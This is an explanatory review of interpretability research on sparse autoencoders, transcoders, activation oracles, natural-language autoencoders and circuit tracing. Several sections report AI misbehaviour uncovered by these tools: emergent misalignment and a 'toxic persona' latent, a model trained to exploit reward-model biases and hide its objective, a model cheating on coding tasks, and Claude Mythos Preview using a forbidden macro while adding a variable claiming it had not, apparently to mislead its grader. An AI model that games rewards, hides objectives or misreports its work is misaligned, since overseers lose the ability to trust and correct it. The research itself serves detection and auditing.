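On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after publishing its pragmatic programme, the team released a much larger collection of SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents it as a way to speed up AI safety research. The collection covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Besides SAEs and transcoders, it includes dictionaries that span several layers at once. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the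 team trained more than a trillion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Releasing new SAEs is compatible with that decision, because the team had never stopped recommending them for exploring a model. Once someone else has trained the SAEs, a researcher can quickly look up which latents fire on a strange response, and this is one of the simple methods that the team wants people to try first. The newer Gemma 3 models should also let researchers study more complex behaviour than Gemma 2 did.

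Gemma Scope 2 also reflects a lesson from the team's negative results. In March, Smith and colleagues had recommended training an SAE on ordinary text and then fine-tuning it on a little chat data. Every SAE for a base model in the collection comes with a version fine-tuned for the corresponding chat model.

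## The case for keeping sparse autoencoders as tools of discovery

Google DeepMind's team still recommended SAEs for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, and other researchers made this the main argument for them. A linear probe detects only a concept that someone has already named. With an SAE, an investigator can check which latents fire on a strange response or differ between two models, and may find an unexpected concept. On this view, the tests of early 2025 evaluated SAEs on the wrong kind of task.

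### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the argument most fully in *Position*, which they first released in June 2025 as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. ICML published a revised version in 2026. They sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. It is an input in detection, steering and unlearning, where the researcher starts with a concept such as "basketball player" or "biosecurity" and wants to act on it. In other tasks the concept is the output, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline.

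Most of the conflicting results fit this distinction. The studies in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, prompting and fine-tuning all specified the concept in advance, while the successes that Peng and colleagues describe all involved finding an unknown concept. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to information missing from the SAE's reconstruction and to chat models' training in following instructions. But probes and steering prompts don't produce a list of candidate concepts.

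A concept can count as "unknown" here even if the researcher is familiar with it. For example, the researcher may know what surprise is but not that surprising headlines get more clicks.

Errors also do less harm in discovery. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 headlines are about protests, and that a latent fires on 600 of those and on nothing else. It is a poor detector because it misses 70% of the protest headlines. But 600 examples are enough to suggest that such headlines get more clicks. The researcher can then have a language model label all 10,000 headlines and test the idea on those labels, without using the latent again.

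This check catches false suggestions but not missing ones. If the SAE has no latent for a concept, the researcher never gets a suggestion to test. That is probably acceptable for a social scientist, but failing to find a latent for deception is only weak evidence that a model isn't deceptive.

The results also don't divide as neatly between known and unknown concepts as the argument requires. SAEs did well at preventing regular expressions and at finding personal data for Rakuten, both of which were known concepts. Linear probes, meanwhile, revealed the same dataset flaws as SAE latents did. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts too, and cite increasingly positive results. The title of their paper's 2026 version, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, no longer includes advice against that use. They also acknowledge that a reader who thinks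 the most important problems involve known concepts could accept their distinction and still see no reason for more SAE research.

### Finding patterns in collections of text

Their main example is HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what in a collection of texts predicts an outcome. Movva also led the work on that method, so the authors are partly arguing for their own approach.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lays out the three steps. The researcher starts with texts that each have an outcome *y*, such as headlines and their clicks. An embedding model turns each text into a single vector, and an SAE turns that vector into a few active latents *z*. A regression then selects the latents that best predict the outcome. One common choice is LASSO, which minimises

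$$\sum_j \Big(y_j - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

The last term is an L1 penalty, like the one early SAEs used, and it pushes most of the weights *β* to zero. Finally, a language model compares texts on which a selected latent fires strongly with texts on which it doesn't fire, and describes the difference as a hypothesis.

According to Peng and colleagues, the SAE-based procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas, using topic models, counting short phrases, or running the same procedure without the SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Most of the other evidence for SAEs as discovery tools doesn't compare them with simple baselines on a discovery task.

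Confounding and chance can still produce false findings. Headlines about protests might get more clicks only because they appear in the politics section, which more people read. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* changes the regression that selects latents so that it accounts for such background factors. Among thousands of latents, a few will also match any outcome by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes testing hypotheses on the same large scale as the SAE generates them. Its SAE learned its concepts from separate text, so the list of hypotheses is fixed before the researcher looks at the data, and the researcher can correct for the number of hypotheses.

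Researchers have used the same approach to compare language models by their output. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Jiang, Sun and colleagues, found that Grok-4 asked users for more context or details more often than GPT-5, by 45.6 points. Other hypotheses concerned more trivial differences, such as malformed characters and the use of backticks around code. Smith and Nanda, who had argued in March for giving SAEs less priority, co-authored the paper. Peng and colleagues mention a comparison of two sizes of the OLMo 2 model, in which the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, like "wood" for "would". In another project, researchers used latents to find that people who compared chatbot replies had often preferred toxic ones, which would matter to a developer training a model on those preferences.

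In HypotheSAEs, the SAE describes headlines, not the workings of a chatbot, so its success is little evidence that latents match the features a model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) gives a reason to separate describing text from explaining a model. A topic model is an older statistical tool that describes each document as a mixture of a few themes. The paper uses a version in which each theme adds a vector to the document's embedding. If a theme's vector always points in the same direction, and only a fixed small number of themes can be present, then finding the most probable mixture amounts to what an SAE with fixed sparsity does. That would explain why SAEs are good at sorting text. It also means that a sensible-looking latent may reflect a common theme in the training text rather than a step in the model's computation, which is why researchers studying models themselves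 had to test what happened when they changed a latent.

### Whether a model recognises a name

Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-authored one of these studies, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which used SAEs to investigate why language models make up facts. The study found directions that detect whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

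The SAEs came from a base model, before any chat training, but changing the same directions in the chat version affected whether it refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism. They also found that changing the directions disrupted the attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) that normally carry facts about an entity to the last token, which is a partial clue to how the directions work.

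The researchers got this idea from the SAE. Once they had it, they could have pursued it without an SAE, by collecting the names of famous and invented athletes and training a probe to tell them apart. The DeepMind team later said the study mattered more as evidence that SAEs are useful for exploration than for what it revealed about hallucinations.

### The persona behind emergent misalignment

OpenAI's example involved a more worrying behaviour. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it gave malicious replies to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. It wasn't obvious what concept to look for, because replies such as a suggestion to rob a bank had little to do with insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used an SAE to find out what had changed inside the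 model.

They first reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions for each. They then took an SAE with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o with text from its original training data. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and calculated how much each latent's average activity had changed:

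$$\Delta_i = \overline{f_i}(\text{after}) - \overline{f_i}(\text{before})$$

The researchers kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each one to see which made it misbehave. This left ten latents. Turning these up made the original model malicious, and turning them down made the misaligned models behave better.

The most powerful latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. The researchers think GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Acting like one of them makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the whole character, including its other behaviour.

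The toxic persona latent also worked as an early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent became noticeably more active at 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active than usual in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

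Wang and colleagues wrote that the work had raised their opinion of SAEs and that they had made progress faster than with simpler methods, though this was their impression rather than a measured comparison. A simpler method also provided a strong hint. When they used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. Anyone who read this could have arrived at much the same theory, though GPT-4o writes no chain of thought. They also reduced the misaligned model's misalignment score to 0.1% without an SAE, by fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code.

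The researchers also admit this was a fairly easy case. They already knew the model misbehaved, they had prompts that reliably brought the behaviour out, and the fine-tuning had been brief. To see whether the method could find a problem nobody had noticed, they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 that changed most. An investigator could have found them by reading those 100, but would have had no test to show which ones caused harm.

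*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) extended the result from GPT-4o to four open-weight models. It used SAEs in the same way and again found that fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with single latents made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the text that best matched these latents, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

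### An auditing game with a hidden objective

Wang and colleagues knew what behaviour they wanted to explain. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had set a harder test, which they called an auditing game. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of investigators to discover what it was.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes how the model was trained. The model learned that reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, have biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate or replies that recommend bottled water. It also learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Some teams could study the model's internals, while others could only talk to it.

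This is a better test of discovery than most because the investigators were not told the hidden objective and their answers could be checked against it. Even Google DeepMind's team counted that objective among the unexpected things SAEs had helped people find.

The main objection is that teams with full access could search the training data, which contained documents that revealed the objective. An investigator might find these documents with an SAE, for example by checking which ones activate a suspicious latent, but an ordinary text search for the right words might also find them. So the game is good evidence that SAEs can help people who have a model's training data, but weaker evidence that they can uncover an objective from the model alone, which is usually all an outside auditor would have.

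### Asking a language model to read activations

Newer tools make that second task look more feasible. They produce English directly, so that nobody has to work out what a latent means.

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. Training took only 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters. They could also use an oracle on fine-tuned versions of the original model without retraining the oracle, which is useful when searching for hidden changes.

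*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles hallucinate, give vague answers, and offer no way to verify that an answer reflects the activation. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and infer the answer from that text. For example, when asked whether the model believes the user is a doctor, the oracle may recover the user's message and infer the answer from it. An investigator who has the message could get the same answer from any language model.

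Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, but activations may contain things that nobody has asked about. Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need such questions because, like SAEs, they train on reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced them. Kantamneni had led the study of 113 datasets. Marks also worked on the NLA paper, as did Mossing, one of the lead researchers on the persona study.

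An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer (AV), turns an activation *h* into a short English text. The other, the reconstructor (AR), tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training reduces the error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(AV(h)) \rVert^2$$

The NLAs in the paper explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the models differ. The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

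*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this ordinary English with an SAE's labels, which someone must add afterwards and which may fail on new data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that SAEs have unpredictable gaps because they can only combine entries from a fixed dictionary.

Anthropic used NLAs when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from little evidence that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, looked for such examples, and found them.

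NLAs also did well in an automated version of the auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why the model from the 2025 game misbehaved. Agents with an NLA did better than the baselines and could succeed without the training data, which the researchers contrast with earlier work. This answers the main objection to the original game for NLAs, but not for SAEs.

### How far the descriptions can be trusted

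A serious weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. Given a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more accurate than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes. They could check statements about the text against the text itself, but statements about what the model is thinking can't be checked that way.

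*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 40 conversations to test whether a monitoring model could distinguish the NLA's account of an activation from rival accounts. When the rivals described other activations, the monitor picked the NLA's account in all 320 comparisons. When the rivals were fluent copies with one, two or four false claims, it did so only 56% to 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The paper attributes this to reconstruction rewarding whatever distinguishes one activation from another, which need not include the claim an auditor cares about. If an account says that Claude suspects it is being tested, an auditor needs to know whether that particular claim is true.

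A high reconstruction score can also come from copying. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested an NLA that reads activations from twelve consecutive tokens. On average, its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens and no description explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full system. Based on its other tests, the paper doesn't treat copying as a major problem at present.

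SAEs are useful for checking an NLA because they fail differently. A latent's value is a fixed calculation from the activation, so nothing is invented at that stage, and the errors come from missing latents and bad labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and active latents, although the descriptions were often too specific to confirm fully from the latents.

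The researchers used both tools on another problem in Opus 4.6. They gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. An attribution graph, which traces how SAE latents influence one another, then showed a latent for "ends in 91" outcompeting one for "ends in 92".

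### Reading off words without training

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a cheaper alternative, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation disposes the model to say, either now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change to an activation there changes the model's final activations, and average the result over tokens and a thousand prompts:

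$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The investigator multiplies an activation by this matrix, then applies the model's usual step for turning a final activation into predictions. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the investigator reads the highest-scoring tokens. The averaging separates what the model is generally primed to write about from what it happens to write in one context.

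They tried the lens on the model from the auditing game. When they asked the model for 17 times 23, the lens's top 25 words at the start of the reply were mostly unremarkable ones like "assistant" and "chat", but they also included "reward" and "bias", which had nothing to do with the question. Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older method that skips the averaged matrix, found neither word in the misaligned model.

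This test was less demanding than the original game because the researchers knew which two words to look for. An investigator who didn't would have had to notice them in a list of 25 and guess why they mattered. The lens also has limits that an SAE may not have. It can detect only concepts that fit in a single token, it doesn't show how they relate to one another, and most of a model's features lie outside the part of the model's activity that it captures. Gurnee and colleagues see the lens as a complement to more expressive tools.

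| Tool | What the investigator gets | What it needs first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one concept | Labelled examples | Detects only a concept someone has named |
| SAE | A list of active latents | Costly training and a label for each latent | Missing latents and wrong labels |
| Activation oracle | Answers to questions | Training on questions with known answers | Vague or invented answers |
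| NLA | A description in English | Training of two language models | False details |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | An average over a thousand prompts | Single tokens only |

### Who still uses sparse autoencoders

Anthropic used SAEs in its safety checks of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In the Opus 4.6 investigation, the hypothesis came from an NLA, though SAE latents still supplied the supporting evidence. An NLA also revealed a problem in Claude Mythos Preview. The model had been told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead whatever would grade its work.

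Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), written for the general public, says that SAEs and attribution graphs have taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are also starting to be used for model diffing, as SAEs were in OpenAI's persona study. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA for one model works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it with little loss of accuracy.

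So NLAs are replacing SAEs at Anthropic as the first thing to try on a puzzling response, but researchers there still study SAEs and use them for checking. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes preliminary work on SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation. Outside Anthropic, the evidence is more mixed. Wang and colleagues urged others to invest in SAEs and similar methods to build an early-warning system for misalignment, but Goodfire's best-known use of SAEs, the detector for Rakuten, looks for a concept that Rakuten had already named.

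These rivals seem least likely to replace SAEs for analyzing large collections of text. An SAE describes every document with the same numbered latents, so a researcher can count them, compare them across groups and put them into a regression. An NLA writes a new paragraph for each activation, so a researcher would first have to turn those paragraphs into a common list of concepts.

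## The case for transcoders and circuit tracing

An SAE latent for rabbits can show that a model is representing rabbits at some point in a text, but not how the model arrived at the concept or uses it afterwards. To explain these steps, some researchers turned to transcoders, sparse dictionaries that imitate what a layer computes. They use transcoders for circuit tracing, following the influence of one latent on another from the prompt to the model's answer.

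This work began before the negative results on SAEs. Researchers proposed transcoders in 2023 and 2024. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) found them at least as good as SAEs on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a comparison favourable to transcoders in January 2025. Anthropic published two long papers on circuit tracing on 27 March, the same month as Google DeepMind's announcement, and had already trained a transcoder with 30 million latents by then.

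*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the first of Anthropic's papers, mentions that SAEs had performed poorly at classification and steering. But it gives a different reason for preferring transcoders, which is that SAEs break down what a model represents and not what it computes. The negative results may have made transcoders more attractive to other groups, but they can't have started the move to them.

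### Predicting a layer's output from its input

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which contains the neurons, processes each token separately. Let **x** be the activation that enters the MLP and **y** the MLP's output. An SAE for this output and a transcoder both rebuild **y** from a few latents, but the transcoder's encoder receives **x** instead of **y**:

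$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert y - W_{dec}\,f(y) - b_{dec} \rVert^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcoder}} = \lVert y - W_{dec}\,f(x) - b_{dec} \rVert^2$$

Both also need a sparsity penalty or a limit on the number of active latents.

Chris Olah of Anthropic illustrates the difference between SAEs and transcoders with a tiny MLP in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). Its two neurons compute the absolute value of a number *x* as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The inputs 3 and −3 both give the output 3, so an SAE on the output has to activate the same latents for both. A transcoder receives the MLP's input instead, and it needs one latent for positive inputs and another for negative ones, just as the MLP needs two neurons.

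Transcoders also make it easier to connect latents in different layers. With SAEs, one latent influences a later one through neurons that switch on and off depending on the whole input, so the strength of the connection changes from text to text. A transcoder replaces those neurons. For two latents on the same token, researchers can multiply the direction that the earlier one writes by the direction that the later one reads to get a direct connection strength that is the same for every text.

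### EleutherAI's comparison

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both kinds of dictionary on the MLP layers of four small models. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear shortcut from the input to the output:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

They believe that the shortcut handles the linear part of the MLP's computation and leaves the latents free for the rest.

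To measure how interpretable the latents were, the researchers had a language model write a label for each of about 500 latents per dictionary. The language model then judged from the label whether the highlighted tokens in a text activated the latent. Half the texts were true examples, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They also measured how much the prediction error of the model under study rose with each dictionary in place. In the table, every dictionary uses 32 active latents per token.

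| Model | Label accuracy, SAE | Label accuracy, skip transcoder | Rise in error, SAE | Rise in error, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

An ordinary transcoder, without the shortcut, had a label accuracy of 85.4% on Pythia 160M but raised the error by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. This may explain some conflicting results. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope release reported that transcoders were strictly worse than SAEs for MLP outputs at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) also notes that ordinary transcoders sometimes reconstruct less accurately and that the shortcut fixes this.

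*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs on a model whose MLP output is always a combination of a few directions from a known list of 8,192. The transcoder did better on every metric, even though the SAE might seem to have the easier task, since it receives the MLP output it has to rebuild. This held at two levels of sparsity and with two other SAE designs.

None of this shows that transcoders would have done better in the tests where SAEs did poorly. When Paulo and colleagues classified texts with a few latents, SAEs and skip transcoders performed about equally, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. Linear probes had beaten SAE latents on such tasks, so there is little reason to expect transcoder latents to beat the probes. Paulo and colleagues could not adapt a standard unlearning test to transcoders. Their advice also concerns SAEs trained on MLP outputs,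 whereas most of the negative results came from SAEs trained on the residual stream.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often carry a concept through many layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then learns nearly the same latent again and again. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. They avoided such chains with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the MLP there and in every later layer. The reconstruction at layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

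$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here *a* is the activity of the latents in layer ℓ′. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

In the graphs for one prompt about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, and a single missing latent is less likely to break them.

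The group trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The largest CLT for the research model had about 88 active latents per token and left about 12% of the MLP outputs unexplained. The largest for Haiku had about 235 and left about 22% unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million latents for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours.

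### How researchers trace a circuit

The first step is to build a replacement model, in which the CLT's reconstruction replaces the output of every MLP. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This test was harder than ordinary text because it included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors also build up from layer to layer.

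To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model in two ways. They fix its attention patterns to those the original model produced on that prompt. They also add an error term at each layer and token, equal to whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

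With attention fixed and the neurons gone, each latent's input is a simple sum. If an earlier latent *s* has activity *a* and its connection to a later latent *t* has strength *w*, its influence on *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a latent for Texas receives input from a Dallas latent with activity 4 and a connection of 0.5, from a latent for states with activity 2 and a connection of 0.3, and from an error term that contributes −0.4. Its total input is 2 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.2, most of it from the Dallas latent. The attribution graph records these influences for every active latent, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens.

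Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The researchers rescale the influences on each node so that their sizes sum to 1, and put them in a matrix *M*. They then add up the influence along paths of every length:

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots$$

If Dallas supplies 0.6 of the input to Texas and Texas supplies 0.5 of the input to "Austin", that path contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The researchers keep the nodes with the most influence on the answer. This usually removes about nine in ten nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group latents with similar roles by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

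The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test its predictions by changing the latents in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's second paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, Dallas led to Texas, and Texas together with "capital" led to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas latents and turned on those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

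### Planning a rhyme

In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected that Claude, which produces one word at a time, would write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. There, latents for the sound of "it" activated latents for the words "rabbit" and "habit". These influenced latents at the end of the second line that made Claude write "rabbit". A second graph, for the word "like", showed that the "rabbit" latents had also activated latents for making comparisons, which helped to set up "like a starving rabbit".

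The researchers tested this by changing the latents at the line break. When they suppressed the rabbit latents, Claude replaced "like" with a word that suited a line ending in "habit". Changing the latents at any other token had no effect on the final word. They then added latents for "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. After a line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

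The experiment is good evidence that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance, because the researchers made their changes in the original model and these affected what it wrote. It does not show how often this happens. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether Claude had no plan in the rest or the CLT had failed to capture it.

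A linear probe on the line break might also have detected the planning, but only if someone had already suspected it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has since studied planning in the open Qwen-3 models with per-layer transcoders, so studying planning doesn't require Anthropic's models or a cross-layer transcoder.

### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even in those cases they explained only a small part of what the model did. The estimate is their own impression, and other researchers might judge the same graphs differently.

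Many of the failures come from faults that transcoders share with SAEs, as Google DeepMind's team had expected. One such fault is missing latents. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, the graph for the scrambled words was almost entirely error terms, so they could not identify what had triggered the refusal.

Latents can also be narrower than the concepts people care about. The group collected twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. Larger CLTs made this worse. Paulo and colleagues found that transcoders were just as prone as SAEs to absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead.

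Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of latents instead of errors. The completeness score gives partial credit for each node whose inputs are mostly explained. The replacement score is stricter and counts only the influence that reaches the answer without coming from an error term. On one prompt, per-layer transcoders and a CLT had similar completeness scores (0.78 and 0.80) but different replacement scores (0.37 and 0.61). *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduced a CLT that can divide its active latents unevenly among layers. Across 100 prompts, this CLT had a replacement score of 0.617, compared with about 0.58 for two alternatives, so more than a third of the influence still came from errors.

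### Whether the graphs show the real mechanism

A more serious objection is that a transcoder can predict a layer's output well but compute it differently from the layer, in which case a readable graph would be wrong. This objection doesn't apply to SAEs, because an SAE that reconstructs an activation well is at least a valid description of that activation.

Olah showed this with his absolute-value example. He repeated one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the data. The original model treats each coordinate separately, even for this input, but the transcoder learned a latent that detected the repeated input and produced the whole answer at once. The sparsity penalty rewards this because the transcoder then needs one active latent instead of three.

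A possible remedy is to compare how the two systems respond to small changes. The Jacobian *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty for differences between the original's Jacobian and the transcoder's:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert^2$$

This removed the memorised latent, although some of the other latents came out slightly distorted. He called the work preliminary and doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match the Jacobian exactly, because superposition blurs it.

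Olah's transcoder replaced a single layer, which limits how far its method can differ from the original layer's. CLTs have more freedom, because one latent can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a hand-wired model that takes four true-or-false inputs and computes whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The model's first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines them. A longer post on the same work, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, reports that a CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs, with enough pressure towards sparsity, reconstructed everything perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Its first-layer latents had memorised the answers and wrote them directly to the second layer's output, so a graph of this CLT would show one step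 instead of the model's two.

The sparsity penalty helps explain why, because it depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a latent's output directions. A latent that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a length of √4 = 2, while four separate latents that each write to one layer have a total length of 4. The CLT therefore incurs a smaller penalty when it computes a result early and copies it to later layers.

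The evidence from real models supports the same conclusion but is less direct. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders under the same conditions had similar numbers in every layer. On a few dozen prompts for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the researchers could not check which graphs were right. The Gemma dictionaries also came from different projects, which may explain part of the difference.

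Readers of the post objected that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked the researchers to test for that. The researchers replied that people use a CLT to learn how a model solved a task, so a CLT that reaches the correct answer by the wrong route has still failed. The disagreement matters most for safety when someone wants to know whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it. One reader had tried penalising each layer's output separately, which should remove the incentive for the shortcut, and had seen little difference.

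Anthropic's own tests give some reassurance about short paths. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one latent on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first latent in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they made the same change in the original and replacement models, the results agreed fairly well one layer later and diverged after that, especially in size. A claim that one latent activates another a layer or two later is therefore safer than a long chain of such claims. The intervention method also guarantees some of the agreement within the layers being changed, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on Claude's output.

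### Explaining attention

Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues call some of their graphs "essentially useless" for this reason. In one example, a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally", but the graph shows only that the name appeared earlier, not why the model attended to it.

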